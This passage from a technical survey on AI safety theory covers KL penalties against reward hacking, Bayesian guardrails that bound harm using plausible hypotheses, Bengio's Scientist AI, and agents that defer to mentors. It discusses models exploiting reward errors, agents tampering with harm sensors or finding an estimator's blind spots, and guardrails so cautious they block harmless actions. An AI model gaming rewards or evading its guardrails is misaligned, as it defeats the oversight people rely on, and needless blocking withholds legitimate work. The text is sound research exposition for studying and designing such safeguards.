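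Researchers disagree about whether the amplified behaviour includes pursuing reward for its own sake, the behaviour closest to the policy in the theorem. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which reward-seeking starts with a very small probability and still dominates if training is diverse enough. A 2026 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reward-seeking grew during the training of one OpenAI model. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help explain such differences.

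### KL penalties in practice

A KL penalty can still reduce the harm from a faulty reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) states that a penalty on each token can significantly reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits errors in its reward, though it often lowers overall performance. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained agents with and without a small penalty to operate graphical interfaces. Rewards during training were almost the same, but without the penalty the agents' choices became much less varied and their scores on recorded tasks predicted success on live tasks less well. Both findings are consistent with the theorem, which concerns optimisers strong enough to find a near-optimal policy.

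The penalty's success also depends on the errors in the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the general problem that a reward model can fit its data well and still give no guarantee once a policy optimises against it. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how often the errors are extreme. Suppose a reward above t has probability 1/t² under the base policy. Raising the chance of a reward above one million to 1 in 100,000 adds at least 10 to the average reward, but the KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.00015 nats. If the probability were e^(−t), the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

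When the errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can therefore earn an enormous measured reward with almost no KL divergence from the base model, while being no more useful than it. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty enough can make true usefulness as high as desired. The two open reward models they tested appeared to be light-tailed. For one of them, they searched for text with an unusually high reward. Producing the best example 1% of the time would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the reward by about 0.02. But they doubt that real errors are independent of usefulness, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why fine-tuning has worked so far.

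Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward removes the heavy-tail problem. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* describes a different problem, which arises even though utility already lies between 0 and 1. The KL penalty there is small because the imitator is uncertain about the person, not because rewards are extreme.

That paper describes all leading language models of its time as KL-regularised to a predictive base model. This is no longer a safe generalisation, since *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent projects, including GLM-4.5 and Olmo, omit the penalty. Omitting it does not make the imitator's uncertainty less exploitable, because an optimiser without a KL limit can choose every policy that an optimiser with one could. Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL limit and replace the base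 policy with a more cautious imitator that asks for help when its plausible models of the person disagree. However, they know of no practical way to build such an imitator for large models.

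## Bounding harm with the most cautious plausible hypothesis

Developers can also leave an agent unchanged and add a guardrail, a program that estimates the probability that each proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is above a threshold. If a mixture predictor supplies the estimate, dominance limits how far that estimate can fall below the true probability.

### From the mixture's estimate to the true risk

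Let w be the prior weight of the truth μ. Adding up the dominance inequality over all the sequences in which harm occurs gives ξ(harm) ≥ w · μ(harm), so

μ(harm) ≤ ξ(harm) / w.

A guardrail that applies the tolerated risk directly to the mixture's estimate can therefore fail completely. Suppose the true hypothesis has a weight of 1/1000 and, under it, an action is certain to cause harm. Its prediction adds only 0.1 percentage points to the mixture's estimate, so a guardrail with a 1% threshold may let the action through. To keep the true risk below 1%, the threshold has to be 1,000 times lower, at 0.001%.

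The required threshold can be extremely small. If the true hypothesis has a 100-bit program, its weight under Solomonoff's prior is 8 × 10⁻³¹, so the threshold for a 1% risk is 8 × 10⁻³³. Hardly any action would pass, because a mixture over all programs gives more weight than that to many hypotheses in which the action is disastrous.

Once the agent has seen some data x, the same argument works with the posterior weight:

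μ(harm | x) ≤ ξ(harm | x) / w(μ | x).

The prior weight is no longer safe to use, because the true component's weight can fall, as it did during the railway's quiet days. Nobody can look up that component's posterior weight either, because nobody knows which component is true. A guardrail needs a lower bound on that weight that holds whatever the agent observes.

### How far the truth's weight can fall

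Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, obtain such a limit by following the inverse of the truth's posterior weight, 1/w(μ | x). By Bayes' rule, when the next symbol is a, this quantity changes by the factor ξ(a | x)/μ(a | x). The symbol has a true probability of μ(a | x), so the expected factor is

Σ μ(a | x) · ξ(a | x) / μ(a | x) = Σ ξ(a | x) ≤ 1, where both sums are over the symbols a that are possible under μ.

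The inverse weight therefore never rises on average. A process with this property is a supermartingale.

Bengio and colleagues compare the inverse weight to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. Suppose an investor buys at the starting price, 1/w, and sells if the price ever reaches 1/(δw), which is 1/δ times as high. If the chance of this were greater than δ, the investor would expect to get back more than the purchase price, which is impossible. This is Ville's inequality, and it gives

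w(μ | x) ≥ δ · w at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If w is 1/1000 and δ is 1%, the truth's weight has at least a 99% chance of never falling below 1/100,000.

Since the regret against the truth is ln(w(μ | x)/w), the result also implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this regret never falls below −ln(1/δ). For δ = 1%, the mixture has at most a 1% chance of ever being more than 4.6 nats ahead of the truth in cumulative log loss. The upper limit of ln(1/w) holds for every sequence, but the lower limit requires the data to come from μ.

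The limit on the weight is also close to the best possible. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, the truth assigns probability δ to a particular first observation, a single rival assigns it probability 1, and their predictions are identical afterwards. If the truth starts with little weight and that observation occurs, which happens with probability δ, the truth's weight falls to about δ times its starting value and stays there forever.

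### The plausible set

The simplest way to use this result is to divide the mixture's harm estimate by δw. That estimate is a sum with one term per hypothesis, and Bengio and colleagues show that dividing only the largest term by δw also gives a valid bound. But both bounds are often too large to be useful. If the leading hypothesis has half the weight and puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, then with w = 1/1000 and δ = 1%, both bounds on the probability of harm are at least 50, which tells us nothing because a probability is never more than 1.

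Using the weights only to select hypotheses, and then taking the highest harm estimate among them, gives a much better bound. The selected hypotheses are like a committee whose members have different theories of the world, one of which is correct. If the correct member is in the minority, the average of the members' harm estimates can be too low, but the highest estimate is always at least as high as the correct member's. The remaining task is to choose a committee that includes the correct theory and leaves out the far-fetched ones.

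To do so, rank the hypotheses by posterior weight, from the highest down, as ν₁, ν₂ and so on. Choose a number α between 0 and 1, and keep the nth hypothesis if

w(νₙ | x) ≥ α · [w(ν₁ | x) + … + w(νₙ | x)].

The hypotheses that pass form the plausible set, a variant of one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda used for imitation. The guardrail uses the highest harm estimate given by any hypothesis in the set.

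The proof that this works is short. The total in brackets is never more than 1, so every hypothesis with a weight of at least α is in the set. If α is below δw, the truth's weight stays above α with probability at least 1 − δ, and the truth stays in the set. The highest estimate in the set is then at least as high as the truth's own:

μ(harm | x, action) ≤ highest ν(harm | x, action) among the plausible hypotheses ν.

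With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step and for every action the agent might propose. The observations need not be independent, so they can depend on the agent's earlier actions.

Suppose an agent at a chemical plant proposes to open a valve, and the mixture has five hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Weight as a share of the total down to this row | Estimated chance of harm |
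|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.1% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.2% |
| C | 0.10 | 0.105 | 3% |
| D | 0.04 | 0.040 | 40% |
| E | 0.01 | 0.010 | 90% |

The mixture's estimate is 2.9%. With α = 0.1, the plausible set is A, B and C, and the highest estimate is 3%. With α = 0.02, the set also includes D, and the highest estimate rises to 40%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would therefore allow the valve to open at α = 0.1 but block it at α = 0.02. With α = 0.2, only A and B remain, and the highest estimate falls to 0.2%. This is less cautious than the mixture's estimate because the set excludes C, D and E.

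In the railway example, a guardrail with α = 0.00001 would keep the train in the station until there had been about 4,600 quiet days in a row. The chance of a run that long before the first landslide is 1%.

The plausible set is finite because each new member raises the running total of weight by a factor of at least 1/(1 − α). If the leading hypothesis has half the weight, the set has at most 7 members when α is 0.1, but it can have about 69,000 when α is 0.00001.

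The guardrail can use a simpler rule when the observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two hypotheses are identical. The truth's posterior weight then tends to 1, so from some point on it exceeds every rival's. After that, the guardrail can rely on the single hypothesis with the highest product of posterior weight and harm estimate. Every rival now has less weight than the truth, so a rival can only have a higher product if its harm estimate is also higher. But the theorem does not establish when that point comes, and an agent whose actions affect its data does not get independent draws.

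### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in the version of the paper published in 2025. The agent faces a ten-armed bandit, a machine whose arms give random rewards. Each arm has ten features that the agent can see, each either 0 or 1. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of those features that are 1 for that arm, and each reward also includes random noise with a variance of 1. The agent has one hypothesis for each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible hidden lists and starts with equal weight on each.

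The agent tends to choose the arms it expects to give the highest rewards. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the agent's goal conflicts directly with its safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps, or earlier if the guardrail blocks every arm.

The table gives the results over 10,000 episodes, for different thresholds on the estimated probability of an explosion.

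| Estimate the guardrail uses | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of harm | Almost none at strict thresholds, many at a threshold of 10% | Generally higher than with the mixture |
| Mixture's estimate | None at strict thresholds, frequent at looser ones | Generally lower than with the true probability |
| Plausible set, α near 1 | Frequent, because the guardrail rarely blocks an arm | Higher at first, then limited by early deaths at a threshold of 10% |
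| Plausible set, middling α | Similar to the mixture, sometimes more and sometimes fewer | Similar to the mixture, sometimes lower and sometimes higher |
| Plausible set, α near 0 | Few | Low, because the guardrail blocks almost every arm |
| Rule for independent draws | Few | Low, as with α near 0 |

Even a guardrail that knows the true probabilities allows many deaths at a 10% threshold, because the threshold applies to each action separately. Bengio and colleagues calculate that an agent that took a 10% risk at all 25 steps would die in about 93% of episodes. By the same reasoning, keeping the total risk below 1% over a million actions could require a threshold of one in 100 million per action.

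The plain mixture did well here partly because the experimenters drew the hidden list at random with the same equal probabilities that the agent used as its prior weights. The mixture's estimates are therefore correct on average over many episodes, so about 1% of the arms that it gives a 1% chance of exploding do explode. The plausible set should help most when the prior strongly favours a hypothesis that is wrong about harm, but the experiment did not include that case.

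The theorem also provides little or no guarantee for most values of α in this test. Each hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/1024, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below 0.00005, and there is no guarantee at all when α is above about 0.001.

A separate test measured how often the highest estimate in the plausible set was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. For larger values of α, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a 50% true probability of harm, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The overall rate was good because of the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate matters least.

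Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* describes the simulations as toy settings in which a computer can do the Bayesian calculations exactly.

### Caution that evidence cannot correct

A single plausible hypothesis that predicts harm is enough to block an action. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple hypotheses may fit even an arbitrarily large dataset and still predict that a harmless action will cause harm. They leave open how much this would hamper an agent, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour.

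The guardrail can make the agent's uncertainty permanent by preventing the experiment that would resolve it. In the two-door example, suppose the plausible set includes a hypothesis in which door B is a trap, and the guardrail counts entering a trap as harm. The agent then always chooses door A and, like the pessimist, never finds out whether door B is good.

Using the highest estimate gives some protection against the malign hypotheses that Xu describes. One that falsely predicts that a dangerous action is safe can pull the mixture's estimate down almost to zero, but it cannot lower the maximum while the truth remains in the plausible set. However, a hypothesis that falsely predicts harm needs only enough weight to enter the set, and it can then block any action, including the safest one available.

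### Choosing α and covering the truth

The guarantee requires α to be below δw, but w is the prior weight of the unknown truth, so a designer has to guess how complicated the world is. For example, α = 10⁻⁶ with δ = 1% covers only truths with a prior weight above 1/10,000. Under Solomonoff's prior, those truths have programs of at most 13 bits.

Lowering α to cover more complicated truths makes the guardrail overcautious again. A truth with a 100-bit program needs α to be below 8 × 10⁻³³. A variant of that truth could agree with all the data so far but add that the next action will be catastrophic. If the addition takes 40 bits, the variant has about a trillionth of the truth's weight, which is far more than it needs to enter the plausible set. Almost any action has a similar variant, so the guardrail would block almost every action.

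No choice of α helps if the true hypothesis is not in the mixture. Suppose the mixture of the 1/4 and 3/4 coins is again predicting a fair coin, and heads counts as harm. With α = 0.01, the 3/4 coin drops out of the plausible set whenever tails lead heads by five or more. The guardrail's upper bound on the chance of harm is then 25%, although the true chance is 50%, and the bound fails in this way infinitely often.

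### Defining and recording harm

The theorem assumes a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues leave that definition to future work, but they suggest that designers could write it in ordinary language and include different interpretations of it among the hypotheses. An action would then be acceptable only if it was safe under every plausible interpretation.

The agent might also interfere with the evidence. One hypothesis might correctly describe when harm occurs, while a rival describes when a sensor records harm. As long as the sensor works, the two make the same predictions, so observations never shift weight from the rival to the true hypothesis. If the sensor fails, the observations match the rival's predictions, and the true hypothesis may lose most of its weight.

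A small α helps until the first failure, because it will probably keep both hypotheses in the plausible set until then. If tampering with the sensor counts as harm under the true hypothesis, the guardrail can block the first attempt. But it has to block that one, because a single successful attempt could remove the only hypothesis under which the next attempt counts as harm.

### Computation

A computer can check each of 1,024 hypotheses before every action, but a realistic model of the world has far too many to check this way. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to estimate the posterior weights, but say that the plausible set is much harder to approximate than the posterior itself. For example, a program that samples hypotheses in proportion to their weight would need about 100,000 draws on average to find one with a weight of 0.00001, even though that hypothesis may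 be the true one.

Even a single hypothesis that explains everything the agent has seen may be too large to work with. Bengio and colleagues hope to find bounds that use partial explanations, similar to the stories people tell, before taking a risk, about what could go wrong. They also warn that a trained estimator will make mistakes, and that the agent proposing the actions could learn to find those mistakes. The proof assumes exact posterior weights, so it doesn't cover an agent that searches for actions whose danger the estimator misses.

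### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has made this kind of guardrail part of a larger programme. His *Introducing LawZero* describes Scientist AI, a predictor that would estimate the probabilities of statements about the world without having goals of its own. It could check the actions of other AI systems and reject those likely to cause harm. LawZero, the Montreal organisation developing it, reports a joint funding commitment of up to $300 million from Canada and Germany. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models.

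*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives an early description of the guardrail that is close to the cautious approach. The predictor estimates the probability that an action violates at least one plausible interpretation of a safety rule. It can also reject questions whose premise is almost impossible, because probabilities conditioned on such premises are unreliable.

The formal safety case in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule. It compares the predictor's estimate of the probability of harm if the system releases an answer with its estimate if the system withholds it. The guardrail blocks the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability that harm occurs and the probability that it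 doesn't, so a rise from 0.1% to 1% adds about 2.3. Both estimates approximate the posterior average over all hypotheses, so the rule gives no special role to the most cautious plausible hypothesis.

The safety case also measures safety by that posterior average. Suppose the true hypothesis predicts that an action is disastrous but has very little weight, while the leading hypotheses predict that it is safe. A predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would approve the action and still count as safe under the safety case. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. They also require the truth to be among the hypotheses, and they leave the definition of harm to the designers.

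Their main theorem addresses the danger that training produces a predictor that systematically underestimates harm. They sort possible predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures distance from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random, and let C be the largest factor by which training raises that share. Then

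probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C · R.

They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They argue that R should be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users through 100 critical replies each. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 of them. They call the 1% illustrative, and the theorem does not assume independence.

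That argument is much weaker when one ordinary error is enough to cause harm. The same 1% would then make one predictor in 100 dangerous. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues restrict their claim to harms that require many errors or very large ones, so it doesn't cover a single moderately wrong estimate before an irreversible action. Nobody can calculate C or R directly, and Bengio and colleagues note that experiments could show that R is large but not certify that it is small. They also acknowledge that many answers that are each acceptable to the guardrail could add up to a serious risk.

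*AI Safety* (2026) proposes using the Scientist AI predictor alongside other, partly independent controls, which could catch some of the actions it wrongly approves. This helps less if the other controls tend to make the same mistakes as the predictor.

There is little evidence yet from trained networks. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues report no experiments and list empirical validation as future work. LawZero's research page describes an experiment on language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, but it tests whether they can detect disturbances to their own internal activity. The models could often identify the disturbed sentence perfectly, but the experiment did not measure how well a network would estimate the harm from an action.

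## Asking a mentor for help

A guardrail can block a risky action but doesn't provide an alternative. If a mentor is available, the agent can ask the mentor to choose the action, and the answer also helps the agent act alone next time. The mentor can be a trusted person or a computer program that people already trust.

An agent that asks at every step is as safe as its mentor but saves the mentor no work. Several methods let the agent ask less and less often while limiting the harm it can do.

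### A cautious imitator

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues design an imitator that asks when its plausible models of the mentor disagree. It selects a plausible set of models by posterior weight, as the guardrail does, and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks with the probability that is left over:

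θ = 1 − Σ lowest ν(a | history) among the plausible models ν, summed over the actions a.

Suppose two models of how the clerk handles a payment are plausible. In the first, she approves it with probability 0.7, rejects it with 0.2 and holds it with 0.1. In the second, the probabilities are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The imitator then approves with probability 0.6, rejects with 0.2, never holds, and asks the clerk with the remaining probability of 0.2.

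When the first foreign-currency request arrives, the rival model gives probability 1 to the clerk emptying the account, and the true model gives it probability 0. Every action therefore has probability 0 under at least one of the two models, so the imitator always asks the clerk, and her answer permanently rules out the rival. An ordinary imitator would have emptied the account with probability 0.999. Asking works only if the true model is in the plausible set, and since that model has a weight of 0.001, the threshold α can be at most 0.001.

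While the true model is in the set, the imitator never chooses an action on its own with higher probability than the clerk would. But the clerk also acts when asked, so the total probability of an action can be up to 1 + θ times hers. If the first model above is the true one, the payment goes through with probability 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.74 instead of 0.70.

### How often the imitator asks

Cohen and colleagues assume that the mentor's policy is one of the models, with prior weight w, and prove that

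expected total of θ³ over all steps ≤ (number of actions) · (24/w + 12) / α³.

The probability of asking must therefore tend to zero, although the number of queries can keep growing. For example, a probability of 1/√t on step t is within the bound and leads to about 2,000 queries in the first million steps.

The bound grows at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w falls because, as with the guardrail, α has to be well below w to keep the true model in the plausible set. With two actions, a prior weight of 1/1000 and a 1% chance of excluding the true model, α is 0.00001 and the bound is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹. An imitator that asked for help once a second could continue for 1.5 trillion years without exceeding this bound. The log-loss regret for the same weight is at most 6.9 nats.

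Cohen and colleagues call this dependence a weakness and don't know whether a better bound is possible. They suggest letting the mentor act alone at the start. If a large share of the wrong models mispredict the mentor during that time, the true model's weight grows exponentially, and the bound can use the larger weight.

The bound on queries also limits how far events can drift from what the mentor would have caused. At each step, the imitator is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the mentor to take any given action, so KL(imitator‖mentor) over t steps is at most about the sum of the θs. If the cubes of the θs add up to S, the θs themselves add up to at most S^(1/3) · t^(2/3), so the average divergence per step tends to zero as t grows. Ordinary training on log loss does not control KL divergence in this direction.

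Another bound limits the probability of events that would be unlikely if the mentor always acted. As an event's probability p under the mentor falls, the bound on its probability under the imitator shrinks only about as fast as 1/(ln(1/p))³. With the numbers above, the bound exceeds 1 for all but astronomically unlikely events, so it is useful mainly for things the mentor would never do, where it is zero. These results hold as long as the true model stays in the plausible set and the world responds to an action the same way whether the imitator or the mentor chose it.

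In a small simulation, the imitator did much better than its worst case. The mentor works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request, she makes four yes/no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a "yes" on each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of the mentor. A client quits if the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own.

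With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client quit. Clients make requests on three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help on about 4% of requests. It was still cautious after 1,000 steps of one run. At that point, the plausible models assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one combination of features for the second client, and the imitator used 0.11. If all models start with equal weight, the theorem's bound for this task is about 2 × 10⁵⁰.

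### The 2021 debate on query costs

Michael Cohen announced the imitator on the AI Alignment Forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) as a way to limit the damage from hypotheses with their own goals. In the discussion, Paul Christiano asked how many queries such hypotheses could cause.

Christiano imagined N equally weighted hypotheses about a person, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses agree on the catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with the rest. The agent cannot tell which decision is dangerous, so it has to ask the mentor every time. The number of queries therefore grows like 1/w, where w is the weight of the correct hypothesis. Christiano thought w might be below 2^(−10¹⁴) for a correct model of a person.

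Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this example and said his own bound was worse. But he considered the example unrealistic because the bad hypotheses make their errors one at a time. If half the models that outweigh the truth mispredict the next observation, each answer removes half of them, and the number of queries grows only like log(1/w). He expected hypotheses with harmful goals to err together too, since they would all tend to err when an error does the most damage.

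Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method for two actions and a person who behaves deterministically. It assumes that malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most m and that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least w. The agent acts alone if all surviving hypotheses agree, or if the weight behind one action exceeds the weight behind the other by more than m, since the malign hypotheses weigh too little to account for the difference. Otherwise it asks for help.

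While the remaining weight is well above m, each answer removes about half of it. After that, each answer removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of w or more. The total number of queries is therefore about

log₂(1/m) + m/w.

If m is one in a million and w is one in a billion, this is about 1,020 queries, compared with a billion for 1/w.

Christiano accepted that this settled the question for deterministic people and Bayesian predictors. For people who act randomly, he expected the amount of help needed to grow like (m/w)² instead. He also thought there was a significant chance that m/w is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, because the simulated civilisations of the malign-prior argument might be much simpler to describe than the truth. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure this ratio. Kosoy hoped to reduce it with a better prior, but Christiano feared that an attacker could exploit any remaining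 flaw.

### Keeping an optimiser close to a cautious imitator

The cautious imitator can also serve as the base policy for an optimiser with a KL budget. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that this limits the optimiser at least as tightly as a budget measured from the trusted person's own policy. Write ξ_α for the cautious imitator's own action probabilities, leaving out the queries. While the true policy μ is in the plausible set, ξ_α never exceeds μ, so

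KL(π‖ξ_α) = Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / ξ_α(x) ) ≥ Σ π(x) · ln( π(x) / μ(x) ) = KL(π‖μ).

Every policy π within the KL budget from ξ_α is therefore also within the same budget from μ. If the clerk would never empty the account, any policy that might do so has infinite KL divergence from ξ_α. If the base policy were an ordinary mixture, the divergence could be close to zero.

An optimiser that must always act may exceed its divergence budget. If the imitator would ask for help with probability 0.2, its action probabilities add up to 0.8, and even the closest policy that always acts has a divergence of ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, on that step. A budget of 10 nats covers only 44 such steps. When the plausible models have no action in common, every policy that always acts has an infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimiser decline to act, and ideally ask for help. They expect this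 to allow somewhat better than human performance, but not the best possible.

Training several networks and taking the lowest probability any of them gives might approximate the cautious imitator. But Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant hypotheses.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

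Benjamin Plaut, Hanlin Zhu and Stuart Russell use no prior weights in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. At each step, their agent sees a situation described by n numbers and either acts or asks the mentor for help. An action's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

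The agent never sees these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. To use an answer in a new situation, it relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Under this assumption, if the agent copies the mentor's action from one situation to another at a distance r, its chance of survival is at most L · r lower than if it asked again, for some constant L.

Even with this assumption, a mentor isn't enough in general. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1. In the worst case, then, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

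Their proof uses situations spread evenly between 0 and 1 and divided into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other action's risk is zero at the section's edges and rises toward the middle, where it reaches 1 in 20,000 if there are 10,000 sections and L is 1. The safe action is chosen at random for each section, so an answer in one section gives no information about the others.

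An agent that faces a million situations and asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored. In those sections it chooses wrongly about half the time, making about 450,000 errors with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of survival is about 1 in 77,000, even though the mentor never fails. If there were a million sections instead, each error would carry so little risk that even an agent that always chose wrongly would have at least a 61% chance of survival.

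The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure simplicity in two standard ways. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of errors an opponent can force on the best learner. A finite Littlestone dimension is enough, and so is a finite VC dimension if the situations are not too concentrated in any small region.

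The algorithm keeps weights on a list of candidate policies and updates them whenever the mentor answers. It queries the mentor occasionally at random, and whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor took only in earlier situations too far from the present one, or never took. The random queries keep errors rare, while the distance check limits the harm from each error. With one feature and a million steps, the algorithm makes on the order of 100 errors, each adding a risk on the order of 0.0001, for a total added risk of about 1%.

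The table gives the order of the bounds for a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Features describing a situation | Regret | Queries | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 72% |

Both the regret and the share of queries tend to zero as the number of steps grows, but with ten features this happens too slowly to be useful. The algorithm also has to update every policy on its list, and for a VC dimension of 10 in the one-feature setting above, the theorem allows the list to have about 10⁵⁶ entries.

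In this model, actions affect the agent's survival but have no other lasting effects that it must plan for. Plaut and colleagues left open whether an agent could learn to earn high reward in a Markov decision process with irreversible actions and no resets, while asking for help less and less often. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a later paper by Plaut and other colleagues, answers that it can. The agent again relies on a mentor and on transfer between similar situations, and both its regret and its number of queries grow more slowly than the number of steps.

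### Delegative reinforcement learning

An agent that only matches its mentor inherits the mentor's shortcomings. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, instead compares the agent with the best policy for the true environment. In every state, the mentor, whom she calls an advisor, must never take an action that permanently loses value and must take the best long-term action with at least some small probability ε. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* contrasts this with a stricter condition, under which the best action had to be the advisor's most likely one.

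Each of the agent's N hypotheses describes both the environment and the advisor. The agent uses Thompson sampling, so it follows the best policy for one randomly picked hypothesis at a time. It discards hypotheses whose weight falls below a threshold. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the action is safe, because the true hypothesis is probably still among them and the advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates the step to the advisor.

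At the two doors, this agent would delegate as long as the advisor avoids door B under some remaining hypothesis. If B is good, the advisor eventually goes through it, which rules out the hypotheses in which B is a trap. Delegating every step would not be enough in general, because even an advisor who chooses at random meets both conditions when no action is dangerous and ε is small enough.

If the agent plans about H steps ahead, its total regret is of order H^(3/4) and the number of delegations is of order H^(1/4). For a horizon of a million steps, these are about 32,000 and 32, ignoring constants. But the constants depend heavily on N, the number of hypotheses. With 1,000 hypotheses, the regret bound is vacuous until H exceeds roughly N⁶ · ln N, or 7 × 10¹⁸ steps. The theorem also requires a finite number of states, and the designer must choose the horizon in advance.

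### Pessimists that respect precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can face any environment in a countable list, including ones in which no situation ever recurs. The agent takes the world-models with the highest posterior weights until they cover a share β of the total, such as 95%, and chooses the policy whose worst-case value across these models is highest. To decide whether to ask the mentor for help, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random from its posterior. It asks if the modeled mentor's value in that world-model exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero.

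The agent needs a mentor because pessimism discourages exploration. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help tends to zero. They give no rate for either result.

Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened before, even if the designers cannot define them. Let E be an event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory. The list of world-models then contains a variant of the truth in which everything is the same until E happens and reward is zero for ever after. Until then, the ratio of its weight to the truth's is a constant, c. While the variant is among the models considered, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. If the truth has prior weight w, the result is

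probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E ≤ (1 − β) / (c · w).

This makes good use of the hypotheses that switch at a decisive moment, but it requires extreme pessimism. If w is 1/1000 and E takes 20 bits to describe, c is about a millionth. To limit the risk to 1%, the agent must consider models that together cover all but about a hundred-billionth of the posterior weight.

Cohen and Hutter found that such an agent does not become indistinguishable from its mentor as β approaches 1. In their example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

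An observer testing the coin for fairness would eventually be 99% certain that it was biased, which would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice. If E is the event of reaching that certainty, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not make the toss that completes it. But E is certain to happen, so the mentor will probably make that toss, after the agent's earlier choices have brought the observer close to 99% certainty. The theorem limits only the agent's chance of taking the last step towards an event, so the agent's earlier choices can still help bring the event about.

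### Golden Handcuffs

Aram Ebtekar and Michael Cohen make an agent cautious in a simpler way in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows rewards as low as −M, where M is large. The agent maximises expected reward under Solomonoff's mixture except when it defers to a mentor. It hands a step to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. On each step t, it also has probability t^(−1/3) of starting to follow a randomly chosen mentor for a stretch, to learn what the mentors can achieve.

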